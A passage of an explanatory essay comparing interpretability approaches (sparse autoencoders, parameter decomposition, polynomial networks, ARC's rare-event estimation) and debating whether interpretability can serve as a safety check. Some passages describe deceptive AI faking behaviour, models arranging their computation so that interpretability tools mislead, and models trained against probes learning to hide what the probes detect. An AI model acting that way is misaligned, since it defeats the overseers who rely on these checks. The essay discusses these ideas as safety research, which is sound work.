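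The main alternative is to study standard networks as they are, and the method with the longest record there is sparse autoencoders. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, they work on frontier models without breaking anything and are good at finding things researchers didn't expect. No polynomial model offers anything comparable, because none of that size exists.

Their weakness is that nobody knows what their errors mean. Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, mostly trying to make the reconstruction more accurate for a given number of active features. Accuracy improved, but the team couldn't say how much error was acceptable or what reducing it would make possible. It learned more from proxy tasks. For example, it had predicted that a classifier built on a few readable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but this was mostly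 false. Attempts to use sparse autoencoders to make models forget particular knowledge also went poorly.

A related tool, the transcoder, learns to imitate an MLP layer by predicting the layer's output from its input through a short list of features, so that researchers can trace how features in one layer produce features in the next. Anthropic uses transcoders in its circuit tracing. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a personal post by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, describes circuit tracing as giving up some rigour to work on frontier models. A transcoder matches the layer on a sample of inputs, so it can be wrong in the same way as the researcher who confused x₁x₂ with x₁². In a polynomial network, researchers could catch the mistake from the weights if the transcoder was also a polynomial.

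Parameter decomposition stays closer to the aims of the polynomial group because it takes apart the weights. It writes them as a sum of simple pieces and adjusts the pieces until the network needs only a few of them for any one input. For example, a matrix that multiplies its first input by 3 and its second by 5 is the sum of two pieces, one for each multiplication, and the network doesn't need the second piece when the second input is zero. Since the pieces add up to the original weights, researchers don't have to study a separate network in place of the real one. But they still have to run the network on data to learn which pieces it needs and when. They can find the eigenvectors of a bilinear layer without any data, though only for one layer and one output at a time.

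*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* names two versions of parameter decomposition, APD and SPD, as promising. It also says that all existing techniques score exactly zero on the strongest tests an explanation's author can devise, so researchers use weaker ones. That applies to polynomial models too, and a fair comparison would use the same test for all these methods.

### Estimating a network's behaviour without running it

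The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI alignment theory, has shown that calculating from a standard network's weights can estimate its average output more efficiently than running it. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, study an MLP with random weights whose inputs follow a standard Gaussian. The usual approach is to run the network on thousands of random inputs and average the results, but they calculate an estimate without running it on any.

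The method keeps a running description of how the numbers in each layer are distributed. The description consists of cumulants, which are a series of statistics. First-order cumulants are the averages and second-order ones the covariances. All higher ones are zero for a Gaussian, so they measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The calculation has four steps:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
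2. At each weight matrix, update the cumulants with an exact formula.
3. At each ReLU, replace the function with a polynomial that fits it well for that unit's mean and variance, and use the polynomial to work out the new cumulants.
4. After the last layer, read off the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated averages.

The user chooses K, the highest order of cumulant to track. In a network of width n, the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ once n is large, so wider networks are easier to estimate accurately. Higher orders take more computation, because a table of third-order cumulants grows with the cube of the width. Wu and colleagues found a compressed form that grows only with the square, and much of their method's advantage comes from this compression.

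For ReLU networks of width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions of the method had about a thousandth of the squared error of sampling that used the same amount of arithmetic. With four hidden layers, they had between a tenth and a hundredth. The advantage shrank with depth, and with eight hidden layers the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. It also often does worse than sampling when they are compared by running time instead of arithmetic, which Wu and colleagues attribute to unoptimised code.

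The results for rare events are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that either fires or doesn't, and estimated how often it would fire. Their estimates were within 30% for events that happen roughly once in 570,000 inputs, using about as much arithmetic as running 5,695 samples. That many samples would have about a 1% chance of including even one such event. If the same were possible for a trained model, a developer could estimate the probability of a catastrophic action that had never occurred in testing, and then train the model to reduce that probability.

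So far the method has good guarantees only for random networks. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would need information about which ones to track. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to supply this as "advice", collected by observing the network as it trains. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's personal account, says that the group doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

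ARC has therefore also chosen an easy case. It studies random MLPs, which have the standard nonlinearity but no training, while Riggs studies trained models without that nonlinearity. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's earlier work, explains that the group moved to random MLPs after methods that use a model's internals had already beaten naive sampling. ARC's choice faces the same objection, that success on random MLPs may not predict success on the networks people use.

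The two programmes also share more mathematics than their choices suggest. Wu and colleagues prove their theorems only for polynomial activation functions, although they expect the proofs to extend to others. In practice, they replace each ReLU with a polynomial, and a bilinear layer would not need that replacement. With standard Gaussian inputs, the average output of a single bilinear layer is exactly the sum of the diagonal entries of its interaction matrix. For example, the average of x₁² − x₂² is 1 − 1 = 0.

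The difficulty returns when layers are stacked, because the first layer's outputs are no longer Gaussian. The average output of two bilinear layers depends on the averages and covariances of the first layer's outputs. With three layers, it depends on averages of products of four of those outputs, and with twelve layers, on averages of products of 2,048. A method for deep polynomial networks would still have to leave out the averages of the larger products, so bilinear layers would remove only one source of error.

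Trained polynomial networks could still be a sensible next step for ARC, as a reader of its announcement suggested, because they contain the learned structure that random networks lack. ARC replied that tensor network diagrams already appear in its algorithm, and that it has been studying estimation for tensor networks as a problem in its own right.

The two might also fit together because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) doesn't need anyone to read a deep polynomial network's full description, so its great length matters less to ARC than to Riggs. *Competing with sampling* says ARC's goal is "full, algorithmic understanding", in which an algorithm takes the explanation as input and produces an estimate. An explanation of a billion terms could work well for that purpose if a computer can use it efficiently.

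### One safeguard or a complete explanation

Nanda doubts that either kind of network will give researchers the certainty some of them want. A common argument for interpretability is that a deceptive AI could fake its behaviour but would find it much harder to fake its internal processing. In 2025 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made an influential case for learning to look inside models before they become too powerful. Nanda once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, by which he means something like a 99.9% chance of preventing a catastrophe. He now thinks no current approach is likely to provide them for superintelligent systems.

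He gives several reasons. Tools miss features, and researchers have no correct answer to compare their explanations with. Models seem to contain a long tail of odd heuristics alongside their clean mechanisms. Finding evidence of deception is much easier than showing that there is none, because a researcher who has explained 99% of a model can't rule out deception in the rest. A clever enough model might also learn to arrange its computation so that the tools give misleading results.

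The weights of a polynomial network supply the missing answer to compare with. They might also let researchers show that something is absent, if someone can prove the kind of limit on unexplained behaviour that Pearce and colleagues hope for. But Redwood's experience suggests that polynomial networks probably don't shorten the long tail.

Nanda wants interpretability to be one safeguard among several. Suppose behavioural tests miss one dangerous model in ten, and an interpretability check misses half of the dangerous models. If the check's mistakes are unrelated to those of the tests, using both misses one in twenty. If the check also misses every model that the tests miss, it adds nothing. A fairly weak check can therefore be valuable if it fails for different reasons. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he praised probes, which are simple classifiers that read one property from a model's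 internal activity, as a boring technique that works. Probes take little compute and need no change of architecture, so on this view there is little reason to wait for polynomial models.

Supporters of full reverse engineering reply that partial methods will eventually stop working and that nobody will know when. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* compares partial methods to debugging by printing out a few values at a time, where each result suggests a misleading story. A proper debugger shows the programmer all their wrong assumptions at once. The post also argues that understanding why a safeguard works is the best way to tell whether it will work on a future model. As evidence of progress, it cites a 2022 circuit that had more than two dozen attention heads, while circuits for tasks of similar difficulty in OpenAI's weight-sparse models need about half a dozen attention channels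 and neurons.

One commenter on the post thinks the goal is impossible because an AI absorbs more of the world's detail than any human can hold. Even to answer a single question with certainty, a person would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. Others have replied that less ambitious methods can achieve less, even at their best. If developers train a model against a probe, for example, they may teach the model to hide what the probe detects. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* adds that ambitious work could in principle guarantee that an AI is reporting its beliefs honestly, and that pragmatic work offers no equivalent.

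Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, takes a middle position in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*. He guesses that reverse-engineering an interesting network is harder than reverse-engineering the Linux kernel, the core of a very large operating system, but that it may be very hard rather than impossible. Small polynomial models are a good place to test this. If researchers can't fully explain a two-layer polynomial network after several years, the commenter's pessimism will look much more reasonable. If they can, they will have shown that full explanations exist for at least one kind of trained network.

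### Short timelines and automated researchers

This work would take time, and many researchers think there may not be much time left. Before small polynomial models could help make a frontier model safer, researchers would have to define a good explanation, produce one for a model the size of GPT-2 small, and repeat this at larger sizes. They would then have to either persuade a developer to change its architecture or adapt the tools to standard networks. Probes and behavioural tests already work on the models that companies sell, so anyone who expects very powerful AI within two or three years has good reason to work on these methods instead.

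Christiano (2026), who returned to run ARC in the summer of 2026, argues in *Returning to ARC* that ambitious work can be worth doing even on a tight schedule. He sees a 20% to 30% chance that existing alignment and control methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. If they did, people would have months or years to find something better while dealing with one emergency after another. AI systems would help, but he fears that their conceptual research might still be "slop" that looks good in the short term, so he would rather have some of the thinking done in advance.

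He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. One of ARC's central bets is that explaining a network's behaviour isn't much harder than finding that behaviour through training, and he thinks this is less likely than not. He still thinks the work is worthwhile because success would greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI, and because ARC will probably find out within 6 to 12 months if the approach is failing. He would judge ambitious interpretability by the same standards but thinks ARC's approach is significantly more likely to succeed. Work on polynomial models would be easier to defend if it had a similar test, such as fully explaining one language task in a small tensor transformer by a fixed date.

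Christiano also expects AI to change less between now and broadly superhuman systems than it has since 2016. That would favor research on standard networks over research on polynomial models, because the systems that need explaining would probably still use softmax and SwiGLU.

Automated research could speed up both. A 2026 post by Anthropic says some alignment work suits AI agents because researchers' time is the bottleneck and an objective benchmark can judge the results. When people have to judge them, an agent's mistakes may go unnoticed. Polynomial models suit automation very well by this standard, because an agent can propose a simpler version of a network and a short program can calculate from the weights how close it is to the original. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is already applying the idea to its own problem through a contest with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine-learning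 competitions. Entrants try to improve on ARC's estimates for random MLPs, and ARC encourages them to use language models.

An agent may score well without producing understanding. When ARC announced its results, one reader pointed out that an agent might find a formula that scores well without any principle behind it. ARC answered that it expects to learn something from any algorithm that is accurate and efficient enough, but that this remains to be seen. The risk is greater for polynomial models because the central problem there is defining what makes an explanation simple or useful to a person. An agent can't score itself against a definition that nobody has written down, and if people judge its suggestions instead, the research becomes the kind of work that Anthropic considers hard to supervise.

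Cheap AI labour might also make the easier mathematics less valuable, since researchers may not need a special architecture if thousands of agents can examine every feature of a standard network. Nanda says he can't predict what a data centre full of skilled interpretability researchers would achieve, and he doesn't rule out breakthroughs. Those agents would still need to tell a correct explanation from one that is merely convincing, and at present researchers can check explanations much more rigorously for a small polynomial network than for a standard one.
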